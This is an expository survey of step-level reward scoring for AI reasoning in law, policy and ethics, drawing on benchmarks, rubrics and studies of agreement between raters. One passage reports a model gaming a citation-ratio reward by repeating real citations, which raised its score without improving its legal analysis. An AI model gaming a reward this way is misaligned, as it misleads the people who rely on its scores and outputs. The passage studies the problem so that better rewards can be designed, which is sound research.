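The advantage of using three dimensions instead of one is less clear. When the researchers used the scores to choose among Llama's answers to a set of preference questions, they picked a right answer 78.57% of the time with all three dimensions and 78.55% with coherence alone. For a second model, coherence alone was slightly better than the combination. Nearly all the benefit in choosing answers therefore came from the coherence score, which an ordinary outcome reward model gives to the reasoning as a whole.

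## Legal reasoning

Law is a natural place to try step-level scoring because lawyers already divide their arguments into named parts. Law students learn a sequence called IRAC: issue, rule, application of the rule to the facts, and conclusion. *MASLegalBench* (2025), a test of legal reasoning by groups of AI models, gives the example of a filing deadline that falls on a Sunday, where the issue is whether a Monday filing is on time.

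### Sorting the steps of a case

Suppose the city has 14 days to issue a fine. The ambulance drove into the park on Sunday the 3rd, so the period ends on Sunday the 17th, and the city issued the fine on Monday the 18th. A model argues for the city:

| Part | Step | How a grader can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | Did the city issue the fine in time? | Against a list of the issues in the case |
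| Rule | The by-law gives the city 14 days. | Against the by-law |
| Rule | By statute, a period that ends on a Sunday runs to the next working day. | Against the statute |
| Application | The 17th was a Sunday, and the city issued the fine on the next working day. | Against the rule's conditions and the case file |
| Application | The extra day is available to the city as well as to citizens, since a court once gave it to a tax office. | By judgment |
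| Conclusion | The fine is in time. | By whether it follows from the other steps |

The two rules are the easiest steps to check, because a grader can look up whether each provision exists, whether the model quotes it correctly, and whether it was in force on the relevant date. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) automates most of this for Chinese statutes. Its program finds the official provision closest in meaning to the model's citation, and accepts the citation only if the name and article number match and the quoted words appear in the official text. Such a program can catch a repealed law only if its database is up to date.

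A citation can pass this check and still be the wrong one. In *LawThinker*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe a model that cited Article 985 of the Chinese Civil Code to conclude that someone can reclaim child support after learning that the child is not theirs. They agree with the conclusion but say Article 985 does not apply, and rely on Article 122 instead. That correction is debatable, because both articles let people recover money from someone unjustly enriched at their expense, and Article 985 mainly adds exceptions.

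Some steps apply a list of conditions to the facts. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a fraud of 50,000 yuan in Hunan, China. A provincial notice classes that amount as "huge", which puts the sentence between three and ten years, and the defendant's confession and the victim's forgiveness reduced it to three years. A grader with a list of sentencing factors would notice if a model overlooked the forgiveness. But some factors also need interpretation, such as whether a theft took place in public.

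A database can't fully check the tax office step. It can confirm that the court decided the tax case, but not whether issuing a fine is relevantly similar. The crew's lawyer might reply that the extra day exists because offices close on Sundays, whereas the city issues fines electronically all week. The case depends on this step, but it is only one of six, so a model that argued it badly and got the other five right would still average 0.83.

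### How a court breaks a tie

When the crew and a witness contradicted each other and neither was more believable, Dung's rule left the ambulance argument undecided. A judge still has to uphold the fine or cancel it. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the side with the burden of proof loses. The standard of proof sets how strong that side's evidence must be for it to win.

*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from insurance. A beneficiary who claims payment for an accidental death must show that the accident was sudden, fortuitous and external. If the evidence points equally to choking, which is external, and to an existing illness, the beneficiary loses, even though nobody has proved that illness was the cause. A grader who follows the court's rule would therefore reject the step "the death had an external cause"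 without finding it false, which doesn't happen in arithmetic.

In common-law countries such as the United States and Britain, a party to most civil cases only has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. A factual step with a 0.7 chance of being true would be acceptable in most civil cases but not if a criminal conviction depended on it, so the grader has to take the type of case into account.

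Standards of proof also affect how steps combine. Suppose each of the three conditions in the insurance case has an independent 0.7 chance of being met. The chance that all three are met is 0.34, so the claim would fail under the product rule. But American judges usually tell civil juries to decide whether the plaintiff has proved each element. Each one passes at 0.7, so the claim succeeds, as it would if only the lowest of the three probabilities counted. Legal scholars have long argued about whether this result is acceptable.

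Courts also give retrospective labels an end point that they otherwise lack, because the parties can rarely reopen a case once the time for appeals has passed.

These rules mostly help with disputes about facts. The burden of proof doesn't settle whether the city gets the extra day, because that question is about what the statute means. A higher court's answer binds the courts below it, but until a higher court has ruled, competent lawyers can disagree, and a grader has no tie-breaking rule.

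### How far lawyers agree on a checklist

A rubric lists items that a grader can mark as met or not met in a legal answer. In *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), lawyers wrote 9,092 items for 500 legal questions, and finance professionals wrote items for 600 financial questions. Each item covers one point and has a weight from −10 to 10, so an answer can lose marks for discussing an irrelevant tax provision.

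Independent experts accepted 93.9% of the items as valid. On 101 tasks, two experts then marked which items two AI models' answers met. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.589 for law and finance together. If about half of the items were met, that kappa means the experts disagreed on roughly one in five. The better AI judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

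The 93.9% is less impressive than it looks, because accepting someone else's rubric item is easier than thinking of it independently. Two lawyers writing their own rubrics for the same question might list different points.

Agreement was higher in two other studies. In *GreekBarBench* (2025), two licensed Greek lawyers scored answers to bar exam questions for facts, cited articles and analysis, with an average alpha of 0.74. For their dataset LEGIT, Lee and colleagues had an AI model turn Korean court judgments into trees of legal issues. Two groups of lawyers then marked which issues a model's answer raised and which it decided as the court had. Their alpha was 0.87.

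That figure is among the best in any study of contested reasoning, but the conditions favored agreement. The researchers kept only cases in which the law dictates the result and excluded those that depend on a judge's discretion. The alpha also seems to cover the total score, half of which depends on whether the model's final order matches the court's, so the lawyers had little room to disagree about that half. Most importantly, the court had already done the difficult work of reaching conclusions, and the lawyers did not have to say whether those conclusions were right.

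AI judges were more lenient than the lawyers on LEGIT because they accepted legal concepts that were similar but not identical to the right one. The stronger commercial models agreed with the lawyers at alphas of 0.62 to 0.74. *LEXam* (2025), which draws on 340 law exams, reports that a panel of AI judges scored reasoning steps much as experts did. *LegalScope* (2026) warns that AI judges can disagree with people on some tasks.

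A reliable checklist may not make a good reward. When Lee and colleagues used their checklist to train a model with reinforcement learning, it decided issues more accurately but covered fewer of them. It is also unclear whether checklists would help with close comparisons, since the experts who graded law students' diagrams agreed well overall but hardly at all on those of middling quality.

### What the AI systems score

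*LegalReasoner* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) scores each step of a model's legal reasoning. *LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) and *Unilaw-R1* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead train models with one score for the reasoning as a whole.

| System | What receives a score | What the score is for |
|---|---|---|
| *LegalReasoner* | Each step | Correcting errors while the model answers |
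| *LawThinker* | Each step that looks something up | Correcting errors while the model answers |
| Sentencing model (Chen and colleagues) | The list of sentencing factors | Reinforcement learning |
| Signal balancing (Hu and colleagues) | The whole text, including the share of its citations that are real | Reinforcement learning |
| *LexReward* | The whole response | Choosing answers and reinforcement learning |
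| *Unilaw-R1* | The whole reasoning | Reinforcement learning |

None of these systems gives a separate reward to each legal step during reinforcement learning.

### Useful steps and sound steps

Shi and colleagues built their training data from 58,130 Hong Kong court cases. Their verifier rates each step on three qualities:

- **Correctness:** whether the step fits the facts and follows legal logic.
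- **Progressiveness:** whether it moves the reasoning towards a judgment.
- **Potential:** the share of sampled continuations from that step that reach the court's actual decision.

Potential is the soft label from *Math-Shepherd*, with the court's decision as the reference answer. The step's score is the lowest of the three ratings. If the score is below 0.5, the system classifies the error and tries to repair it, for example by looking up the statute again.

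The full system matched the court's decision in 80.3% of cases, compared with 74.5% without verification and correction. Replacing the trained verifier with an ordinary prompted model gave 78.1%, so training on step labels accounts for about two of the roughly six percentage points gained. The task was easier than predicting a real judgment because GPT-4 had filled out the case descriptions using the courts' own reasoning, although the researchers then checked that the descriptions did not reveal the decisions.

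Yang and colleagues object that this verifier mainly tests whether a step helps to reach the right conclusion, rather than whether the reasoning follows legally prescribed procedures. The verifier was 85.7% accurate on 160 hand-labeled steps. Its accuracy fell to 78.3% without potential, which looks ahead to the verdict, and to 80.6% without correctness, which judges the step itself. Potential therefore mattered at least as much as correctness, which gives the objection some support.

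The objection is a little too strong, because a step must also pass the correctness test. The more serious problem is that a sound argument for the losing side is unlikely to lead to the court's verdict, so it gets a low potential score, which is enough to fail the step. Like retrospective labels, these scores would discourage a model from raising objections.

Yang and colleagues' LawThinker system checks each search result before the model uses it. Some checks compare a citation with a database of statutes. Others use a model to judge whether the statute fits the facts or whether the steps are in the required order. The same model writes the reasoning and makes these judgments, under different instructions, so the judgments may repeat mistakes in the reasoning.

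LawThinker's checks helped most where checking was easiest. In drafting complaints, LawThinker scored 87.7 for following the required format, compared with 71.4 without searching and 50 to 53 with several methods that searched without these checks. In simulated civil trials, it scored 23.2 for citing the right law, compared with 21.2 for the best of those search methods.

### Rewarding a list of sentencing factors

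Chen and colleagues have a model list the sentencing factors in a criminal case before it predicts the prison term. A judge model, Qwen3-32B, rates whether the facts support the listed factors. That rating makes up a fifth of the reward, and the rest depends on whether the predicted sentence falls in the right range.

On 1,698 cases from a separate dataset, accuracy after 140 training steps was 38.4% with the factor reward and 36.2% without it. Accuracy was also one to four percentage points higher with the reward at the four earlier checkpoints. This is modest but fairly consistent evidence that rewarding an intermediate list can improve the final answer.

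Three legal experts rated the factor lists for 200 cases from 1 to 10, and their scores correlated with one another at 0.637. Qwen3-32B's scores correlated with the experts' combined score at 0.587, which Chen and colleagues consider reasonably close. This comparison favors the model because a combined score is less noisy than one expert's. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a fourth expert's scores would correlate with the combined score at about 0.73. GPT-4o's correlation was only 0.324, possibly because it was trained on less Chinese legal text.

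### Rewarding real citations

Hu and colleagues add six extra rewards to the usual one for right answers. These cover formatting, style, whether the cited statutes are real, and whether those statutes support the conclusion. Only one of these is active at a time. When it stops improving results on a separate set of cases, the system drops it, returns to the best version of the model so far, and moves on to the next.

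The citation reward is the number of real citations divided by the total number of citations. An answer that cites three statutes, one of them invented, scores 2/3, or 0.67. If the model cites each of the two real statutes five times, the score rises to 10/11, or 0.91, even though the invented statute is still there.

A model trained with this reward throughout did much the same. Its citation score rose from 0.542 to 0.934 and its average number of citations per answer from 3.18 to 12.46, but its score for applying the right statutes barely changed, from 0.667 to 0.669. When the researchers dropped the reward at the right time, answers averaged 4.27 citations and the score for applying statutes reached 0.681. Counting each statute only once would prevent repetition, but a model could still pad its answers with real but irrelevant statutes.

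The extra rewards contributed little. Training on example answers raised the average score on a Chinese benchmark from 0.641 to 0.767. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only right answers brought it to 0.768, and adding all six extra rewards at once gave a score within 0.002 of that. The full schedule reached 0.779, but some of that gain came from returning to the best earlier version, without which the score was 0.772.

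### Rewarding the whole chain of reasoning

*LexReward* comes closest to defining what makes a chain of legal reasoning good. Cai and colleagues worked with legal experts to choose four criteria:

- **Order:** premises come before the conclusions that depend on them.
- **Completeness:** no necessary step is missing.
- **Correctness:** the facts or the law support each inference.
- **Non-redundancy:** steps do not repeat or contradict one another.

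A program applies these criteria when a task prescribes its steps, and an AI judge applies them otherwise. The researchers used the scores to rank answers from five models, then trained a reward model on those rankings. The reward model returns a single number for each response, so the reinforcement learning signal doesn't show which step was at fault.

The test had 1,000 Chinese tort cases. The table shows the overall score and five of the test's seven aspects. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate selected answers. Both kinds of reinforcement learning started from the fine-tuned model.

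| | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | Then outcome reward | Then learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed issues | 34.20 | 39.00 | 36.50 | 37.30 |
| Statutes | 42.10 | 39.40 | 37.90 | 39.55 |
| Liability | 34.30 | 35.05 | 35.55 | 35.20 |
| Damages | 28.45 | 35.15 | 34.00 | 36.70 |
| Judgment | 26.46 | 36.06 | 37.64 | 38.49 |
| Overall | 53.55 | 55.99 | 55.29 | 56.40 |

The learned reward added 0.41 points to the score from supervised fine-tuning, a gain that could easily be due to chance. If the difference between two models' scores on the same case had a standard deviation of 15 points, the average difference over 1,000 cases would have a standard error of about 0.5. The learned reward's 1.11-point lead over the outcome reward is more convincing but still small.

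GPT-4o did the scoring. In the study by Chen and colleagues, it agreed with Chinese legal experts less than any other judge did, though on a different task. A difference of 0.41 points may reflect GPT-4o's preferences more than the quality of the legal reasoning.

Cai and colleagues argue that their reward works by supervising the reasoning that leads to an answer. The gains only partly fit this explanation. Compared with supervised fine-tuning, the largest improvements were in the judgment and the damages, which come at the end, while the score for identifying disputed issues fell. The untrained model also scored better on statutes than any version in the last three columns, although statutes are among the easiest parts to check against a source.

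A different reward from the same study did much better. It scores whether a response correctly identifies the people involved, the facts, the statutes and the decision. On 3,000 questions with keyed answers, it raised the average score from 60.6 to 66.7, compared with 60.9 for an outcome reward. The AI judge that assigned the reward never saw the reference answers, so this is good evidence that a reward built without an answer key can lead to answers that match the key. Checking the elements of a case seems to have been more useful than grading the order and completeness of an argument. However, the model trained with the outcome reward scored higher on predicting the right statute, at 80.5 compared with 78.6.

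*Unilaw-R1* relies more heavily on an answer key. A judge model scores the legal validity of the reasoning as 0, 1 or 2 by comparing it with the official answer to a multiple-choice question. Cai, Zhao and colleagues weight this score so that it adds at most 0.2 to the reward, while a right answer adds 0.9. They report faster learning and higher accuracy with the validity score than without it, but acknowledge that they did not evaluate the model's step-by-step reasoning.

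Their model gained more from having its steps checked as it answered. One model scored each step and another rewrote the weak ones. After one round, accuracy on the team's own test was 50.5%, compared with 45.7% for a majority vote. Some of this gain may have come from the outcome reward model that chose which answers to keep.

In these studies, checking steps while the model answers improved scores by roughly five or six points, whereas rewarding the factor list, the citations or the chain of reasoning during training added between 0.4 and about two. The tests differ too much for a precise comparison, but a larger gain from checking makes sense because reinforcement learning needs a more reliable scorer. But checking uses more computing power for every question.

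### Beyond Chinese statute law

Most of these systems deal with Chinese law, where the rule in a case is usually a statutory article that a program can look up. In common-law systems, judges also develop the law through their decisions, so a lawyer may have to work out the rule from earlier cases. A grader can confirm that a precedent exists, that no later court has overruled it and that the quotation from it is accurate. But deciding what principle the case established takes judgment, so a grader can check fewer steps against a source.

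The Hong Kong cases in *LegalReasoner* are the main common-law test. Verification and correction improved accuracy by 5.8 points on these cases and by 6.0 points on criminal cases from mainland China, so the method does not seem to depend on statutes. But Shi and colleagues left out the Court of Appeal and the Court of Final Appeal, where arguments about precedent matter most, because the case descriptions were often incomplete.

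Hu and colleagues also tested their system on three tasks from LegalBench, an American benchmark. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 0.627 to 0.688 on questions about judicial ethics in New York and from 0.927 to 0.964 on a task about causation. The third task, calculating tax under a statute, hardly tests case law. The results don't show how much the extra rewards contributed to these gains.

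Common-law judgments can also be hard to divide into steps. *Falkor-IRAC* (2026) turns Indian judgments into diagrams of issues, rules, applications and conclusions. The same format worked for bail, employment and constitutional cases, but the system's confidence was consistently lower for constitutional cases, where a single judgment may decide several overlapping issues.

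## Policy reasoning

Graders can check a legal conclusion against a court's decision, but a policy recommendation has no official answer, and its effects may take years to appear. Policy arguments also mix several kinds of claim. They usually state a problem and a goal, list options, predict the effects of each, weigh those effects and recommend one option.

### The steps of a congestion charge

Suppose a model recommends that a city charge drivers 5 euros to enter the center at rush hour. The figures below are invented.

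| Part | Step | Kind of step | What a label could record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Rush-hour traffic in the center averages 12 km/h. | Documented fact | Whether the city's measurements show this |
| Goal | The city should cut delays, even if some drivers pay more. | Value judgment | How many graders accept the goal |
| Options | The city could introduce a charge, add bus lanes or change nothing. | Judgment about completeness | Whether a serious option is missing |
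| Evidence | Traffic fell by 18% in another city after it introduced a charge. | Documented fact | Whether the source supports the figure |
| Predicted effect | A charge here has a 70% chance of cutting traffic by at least 10% within a year. | Forecast | How close the probability comes to what happens |
| Weighing | Shorter journeys matter more than the burden on low-income drivers. | Value judgment | How many graders accept the weighing |
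| Recommendation | The city should introduce the charge. | Inference | Whether it follows from the other steps |

A grader can check the documented facts now, much like citations in a legal argument. The forecast needs a label that reflects its probability. The Brier score is a common choice. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The 70% forecast scores 0.09 if traffic falls by enough and 0.49 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% will average 0.21, while one who exaggerates to 90% will average 0.25.

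A single bad score doesn't show that the forecast was unreasonable, because a 70% forecast should fail three times in ten. If the city rejects the charge, nobody will learn what effect it would have had. Even if the city adopts it and traffic falls, a recession may be the cause. A grader who can't wait for the outcome, or will never learn it, could instead label whether the evidence available at the time licensed the forecast.

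Graders can't settle the two value judgments by consulting a source or by waiting. If they mark them right or wrong, a model trained on the labels will learn the graders' politics. Graders can still check whether the recommendation follows if one accepts the goal and the weighing.

### Why one calculation is not enough

Cost-benefit analysis combines these different kinds of step by converting every effect into money. Suppose the charge would save travelers 2 million hours a year, worth 10 euros each. It would cost 8 million euros to run, and the trips people give up would be worth another 5 million. Drivers' payments cancel out because the city receives them. The net benefit is 20 − 8 − 5 = 7 million euros.

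If an hour is worth only 6 euros, the result is a loss of 1 million euros. The loss is the same if an hour is worth 10 euros but the charge saves only 1.2 million hours. Someone who sees only the total can't tell whether the recommendation depends on a judgment about how much people's time matters or on a forecast of hours saved.

The philosophers Sven Ove Hansson and Gertrude Hirsch Hadorn have a more basic objection, which Cacean summarizes. Under great uncertainty, politicians may not know all their options, the possible consequences or how probable those are, and they may be unsure what to value. A calculation needs all of these as inputs. Hansson and Hirsch Hadorn consider such uncertainty normal in politics, so they propose examining the arguments for and against each option, whatever theory of decision-making those arguments rely on. A cost-benefit result can be one of those arguments.

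Gregor Betz and Georg Brun supply tools for this approach, including argument maps and templates for valid practical arguments. A template for the congestion charge might have these premises:

1. The city should cut delays.
2. The charge would probably cut them.
3. No other available option would do so at a lower cost.
4. The charge has no side effects bad enough to rule it out.
5. If all of this is true, the city should introduce the charge.

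The fifth premise makes the argument deductively valid, so anyone who doubts the conclusion must doubt at least one premise. This helps a step grader, because an objection about bus lanes clearly concerns premise 3 and one about low-income drivers concerns premise 4. But the template gives no method for scoring a premise. Premise 3 is especially hard to score, because someone who doesn't know all the options can't confirm it. Case studies illustrate the approach but don't measure how often two analysts would reach the same verdict.

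### How reliably people grade intelligence reports

US intelligence agencies have a checklist for analytical reasoning, and researchers have measured how well graders agree when they use it. After the September 11 attacks and the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs, Congress required the agencies to adopt analytic standards. A directive known as ICD 203 sets out these standards, which include describing the quality of sources, explaining uncertainty, separating evidence from assumptions and considering alternatives. An oversight office turned them into a rubric, with detailed descriptions of poor, fair, good and excellent work on most criteria.

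In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) had 15 people apply eight of the criteria to 64 reports on hypothetical intelligence problems. The raters had or were studying for humanities research degrees, and had experience marking essays. They trained for two hours, practicing on sample reports until they seemed to interpret the rubric the same way.

The reliability of one rater's total score was 0.37. Averaging raised it to 0.61 with three raters, 0.77 with six and 0.90 with all fifteen, close to what the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. Removing one criterion, the effective use of visual information, raised the reliability of three raters from 0.61 to 0.76, almost as much as doubling their number. A developer with a limited budget should therefore look for bad criteria before hiring more raters.

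Marcoci and colleagues caution that consistent averages may still fail to measure the quality of reasoning, and the raters also had doubts. Some called the exercise box-ticking, because a report could earn marks for putting information under separate headings even when it did so badly. One complained that a report could score highly without answering the question. Another noted that a probability with a mistaken explanation lost marks, while one with no explanation was rated "fair".

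The criterion "makes accurate judgments and assessments" gave 0 for an unclear judgment, 1 for a conditional one and 2 for an unconditional one. This created a further problem, because a report that sensibly made its conclusion depend on an unresolved fact would score lower than one that ignored the uncertainty.

### How reliably people grade medical evidence

Health policy has a more developed system called GRADE, which rates the evidence for a treatment's effect as high, moderate, low or very low quality. Evidence from randomized trials starts high and evidence from observational studies starts low. Reviewers can then raise the rating, or lower it for reasons such as bias in the studies, inconsistent results or imprecise estimates.

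A study of GRADE provides unusually direct evidence that a structured procedure can increase agreement between raters. In *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013) asked 10 students of health research methods and 15 members of the GRADE working group to rate the evidence on 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then using GRADE. With two raters, reliability rose from 0.31 to 0.66 among the students and from 0.27 to 0.72 among the members. These figures seem to describe the average of two raters' ratings, because reliability with three and four raters increased about as much as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts for averages. If so, a single rater using GRADE had a reliability of about 0.5.

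This comes close to testing whether critical questions help people agree on whether a step is sound. The test is not quite fair because everyone used GRADE second, after already thinking about the evidence. GRADE's rules also create some agreement by having all raters give evidence from randomized trials the same initial rating.

Agreement was much lower when experienced reviewers applied GRADE to three of their own systematic reviews, which are studies that collect and assess all the research on a question. In *From the Trenches* (Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues, 2012), two reviewers independently rated the evidence in each review. The table gives kappas, or the percentage of matching ratings where kappa could not be calculated because one reviewer's ratings were all the same.

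| What the reviewers rated | Bronchiolitis | Shoulder injuries | Hip fractures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency of results | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Risk of bias | 0.41 | 33% | 0.06 |
| Precision | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Overall quality | 0.44 | 58% | 0.18 |

Consistency did best in two of the three reviews, probably because the reviewers could often rely on a standard statistic for how much results vary between studies. They generally called results inconsistent if the statistic was above 50% and consistent if it was below 20%. To judge precision, they had to decide how large an effect would matter to patients and doctors, and many fields have no accepted threshold. A policy analyst would have the same difficulty deciding how much faster traffic must move to justify a congestion charge.

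Tools for judging the risk of bias in individual trials show a similar pattern. Cochrane, an international network that publishes systematic reviews, currently uses a tool called RoB 2. In *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*, Higgins, Savović and colleagues explain that reviewers answer a fixed series of "signalling questions" about a trial, and an algorithm proposes a judgment of low risk, some concerns or high risk for each domain of bias. Two reviewers who give the same answers will therefore get the same proposed judgment.

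In practice, reviewers often disagree. In *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020) had four raters apply RoB 2 to 70 trials and found a kappa of only 0.16 for the overall judgment. Across the domains, kappa ranged from 0.45 for how the trial had randomized its patients to 0.04 for whether departures from the assigned treatment had biased the results. The overall judgment usually follows the worst-rated domain, so a disagreement about one domain can change it even if the raters agree on the rest.

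The older Cochrane tool had a similar split in *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers*, where agreement on physical therapy trials was 0.62 for how the trial generated its random sequence but 0.02 overall. Clearer instructions can help. In *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2)* (Borrelli, 2022), four raters agreed better on RoB 2 after a practice exercise and with a guide written for their topic.

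### Rewarding steps by fixed rules

Because risk-of-bias assessment has fixed questions and rules, Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Verification*, used it to test a reward that needs no AI judge during training. A model reads a report of a medical trial, answers a prescribed series of questions and predicts the official risk rating. On randomization, the main rules are:

| Question | Answer that raises concern | Resulting risk |
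|---|---|---|
| Did the trial report how it randomized patients? | No | Moderate |
| Was the method random? | No | High |
| Could anyone predict the sequence? | Yes | Moderate |
| Were the groups probably unbalanced at the start? | Yes | High |

The first answer that raises concern determines the risk rating, and if no answer does, the risk is low. A program gives the model credit for asking the right question at each step, choosing the right answer and reaching the right final rating. If each check is worth one point, a perfect response to the four questions scores 9. A model that wrongly calls the sequence predictable, and so predicts moderate risk instead of low, still scores 7, whereas under outcome supervision it would score 0.

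The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and tested its accuracy on three sets of assessments.

| Training | CochraneForest | RoBBR, Cochrane reviews | RoBBR, other reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 35.8% | 36.4% |
| Reward for final ratings | 81.5% | 63.1% | 56.8% |
| Reward for final ratings and rule-checked steps | 87.9% | 65.2% | 60.7% |

The step reward improved results on all three sets by two to six percentage points, but most of the improvement came from rewarding the final rating. With step rewards alone, accuracy on CochraneForest was only 40.2%.

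Replacing the rule-checked step reward with scores from an AI judge gave 78.2%, and replacing it with a reward model trained for medical reasoning gave 76.8%. Both scorers did clearly worse than the fixed rules. Pronesti and colleagues write that such learned scorers substantially improved on training with final ratings alone, but their results show the opposite, since final ratings alone gave 81.5%.

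The rules also made the reasoning more coherent. The trained model's final rating matched the one implied by its own answers in 89.5% of cases, compared with 50.7% for the best of three much larger models without this training. This coherence lets a reader use the steps to see why the model gave its rating.

The labels still depend on AI judgment, however. Llama 3.1 405B wrote the official answers to the intermediate questions, and its prompt included the correct final rating and asked it to justify that rating. It may therefore have chosen answers that fitted the rating instead of reading the trial independently. Two master's students checked 20 examples and accepted 96.7% of the labels, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. The model being trained can learn any mistakes Llama made, although it can't learn to get better labels through persuasive wording because the labels are fixed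 before training.

Even strong models have trouble following such rules from start to finish. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, tested ten models on RoB 2. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 98.9% of the time about which questions applied. Its judgments matched its own answers between 58% and 99% of the time across the five domains. The whole assessment was consistent in only 45.1% of cases, close to the product of the five domain rates, 47%. A program could remove these errors by applying the rules to the model's answers, so graders would only have to check the answers.

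Many tasks have no rules for checking individual steps. A follow-up paper, *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026), ranked a model's attempts first by whether the final answer was right, and used a learned step scorer only to order attempts that were equally right or wrong. On risk of bias, this averaged 59.5, compared with 57.7 for rewarding final answers alone and 60.8 for the earlier rule-checked method. On medical exam questions, which have no rule-checked steps, it raised average accuracy from 62.7% to 65.2%. A learned scorer may therefore be useful for breaking ties where it is too unreliable to be the main reward, but this design still requires an answer key.

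### What fixed rules leave out

A rule can produce agreement by leaving out a relevant difference. Suppose two trials each lose 15% of their patients, one because the patients moved to another city and the other because the drug made them ill. A rule that allows at most 10% missing data treats the trials alike, although the second is much more likely to give a biased result. In meeting slides about a simpler alternative to RoB 2, Cochrane (2025) argues that percentage limits don't account for the circumstances in which missing data cause bias, and that there is no meaningful way to set them. The simpler tool may still be easier to apply consistently. In *Assessment of Bias in Clinical Trials with LLMs Using ROBUST-RCT*, human reviewers using it had a kappa of 0.49 before discussing their answers, though they rated different trials from those in the RoB 2 study.

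GRADE's starting points would cause a similar problem for the congestion charge. Most evidence about such charges would come from comparing traffic before and after a city introduced one, so GRADE would initially rate it as low quality. Hartling and colleagues object that this rule treats all observational studies alike, even though some control for other causes much better than others. A model trained on the rule might learn to dismiss the best evidence a city can get.

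These checklists also cover only part of a policy argument. The studies of GRADE measured agreement on the quality of evidence, which is separate from how strongly to recommend a treatment. Risk-of-bias tools are used even earlier, to judge whether one trial's result can be trusted, and the intelligence standards require analysts to stay politically independent. None of the agreement figures measures whether graders could agree that shorter journeys matter more than the burden on low-income drivers.

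None of the step rewards described here was trained on policy analysis. VersaPRM already covered several sciences when Pronesti and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no ready-made process reward model existed for scientific reasoning outside mathematics, so their claim was slightly too broad. But VersaPRM was trained on exam questions with answer keys. The same rule-based method could check whether a policy memo cites a real traffic survey, includes the option of changing nothing and gives a probability for its forecast, though a memo could pass all three checks and still recommend the wrong policy.

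## Moral reasoning

People who agree on every fact of a moral dilemma can still disagree about what someone should do, so later events may not show whether an answer was right, as they do for a traffic forecast. If several conclusions are defensible, graders may only be able to assess the reasoning.

*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers that test the moral competence of language models. All but one tested the models' verdicts, and 52 compared the models' judgments with a reference standard, such as the views of crowd workers. Fewer than half asked for justifications. Snoswell and colleagues argue that questions on which reasonable people disagree often have no single correct answer, so tests should focus more on the quality of the reasoning. Lazar's research group, the MINT Research Lab, accepts that people also dispute what good reasoning is, "but plausibly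 less so". The low agreement between graders on the general quality of arguments is a reason for caution about this claim.

### How *MoReBench* scores an answer

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tries to grade moral reasoning this way by pairing 1,000 dilemmas with 23,018 criteria from 53 experts in moral philosophy. In one dilemma, the leader of a Himalayan expedition has minutes to decide whether to push on or turn back. It is the expedition's last chance of the season to collect medical data, but its most reliable climber shows early signs of altitude sickness.

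One expert wrote the rubric for each dilemma and a second reviewed it. Every criterion belongs to one of five dimensions. The last column of the table shows the average result for 14 models from 2025, based on the reasoning they wrote before answering.

| Dimension | What it asks | Share of criteria | Satisfied by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying | Does the reasoning notice the relevant considerations and assumptions? | 38.6% | 52.7% |
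| Clear process | Is it systematic and well supported? | 13.1% | 53.6% |
| Logical process | Does it explain how the considerations interact? | 24.2% | 47.9% |
| Helpful outcome | Does it clarify the available actions and their implications? | 16.1% | 50.1% |
| Harmless outcome | Does it avoid illegal or harmful advice? | 7.9% | 81.1% |

Each criterion has a weight $w_j$ from +3, for something critically important, to −3, for a critical flaw. No criterion has a weight of zero. The score is

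$$s = \frac{\sum_j |w_j|\,c_j}{\sum_j |w_j|}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets a positive criterion or avoids a negative one, and 0 otherwise. Here are two answers scored on three criteria adapted from the Himalayan rubric.

| Criterion | Weight | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that turning back could set back a treatment for lack of oxygen | +3 | Yes | Yes |
| Identifies Alex as the strongest climber | +2 | No | Yes |
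| Claims that one option is universally correct | −3 | No | Yes |

The first answer scores (3 + 0 + 3)/8 = 0.75, and the second scores (3 + 2 + 0)/8 = 0.63. A blank page would score 0.38 for avoiding the flaw, but only roughly 0.10 on the whole benchmark, because negative criteria carry only about a tenth of the weight there.

### Applying a rubric and choosing its content

Two experts independently marked whether three models' answers to 100 dilemmas met the criteria. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.75, which means they disagreed on roughly one in eight criteria if about half were met. Their agreement was higher than that of the legal and financial experts in *PRBench*.

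The best AI judge, GPT-5, reached an F1 of 77.46 out of 100 against the experts' labels. F1 accounts for both the cases a judge misses and those it wrongly counts. The 77.46 was the lowest of GPT-5's five scores, one for each of the three models and one for each of two kinds of dilemma. Chiu and colleagues chose GPT-oss-120b, which scored 76.29 at about an eightieth of the cost.

They also had experts write essays at the level of a middle-schooler, a college student and a trained philosopher. Scores differed significantly across the three levels, but, as with the law students' diagrams, large differences in quality are easier to detect than small ones.

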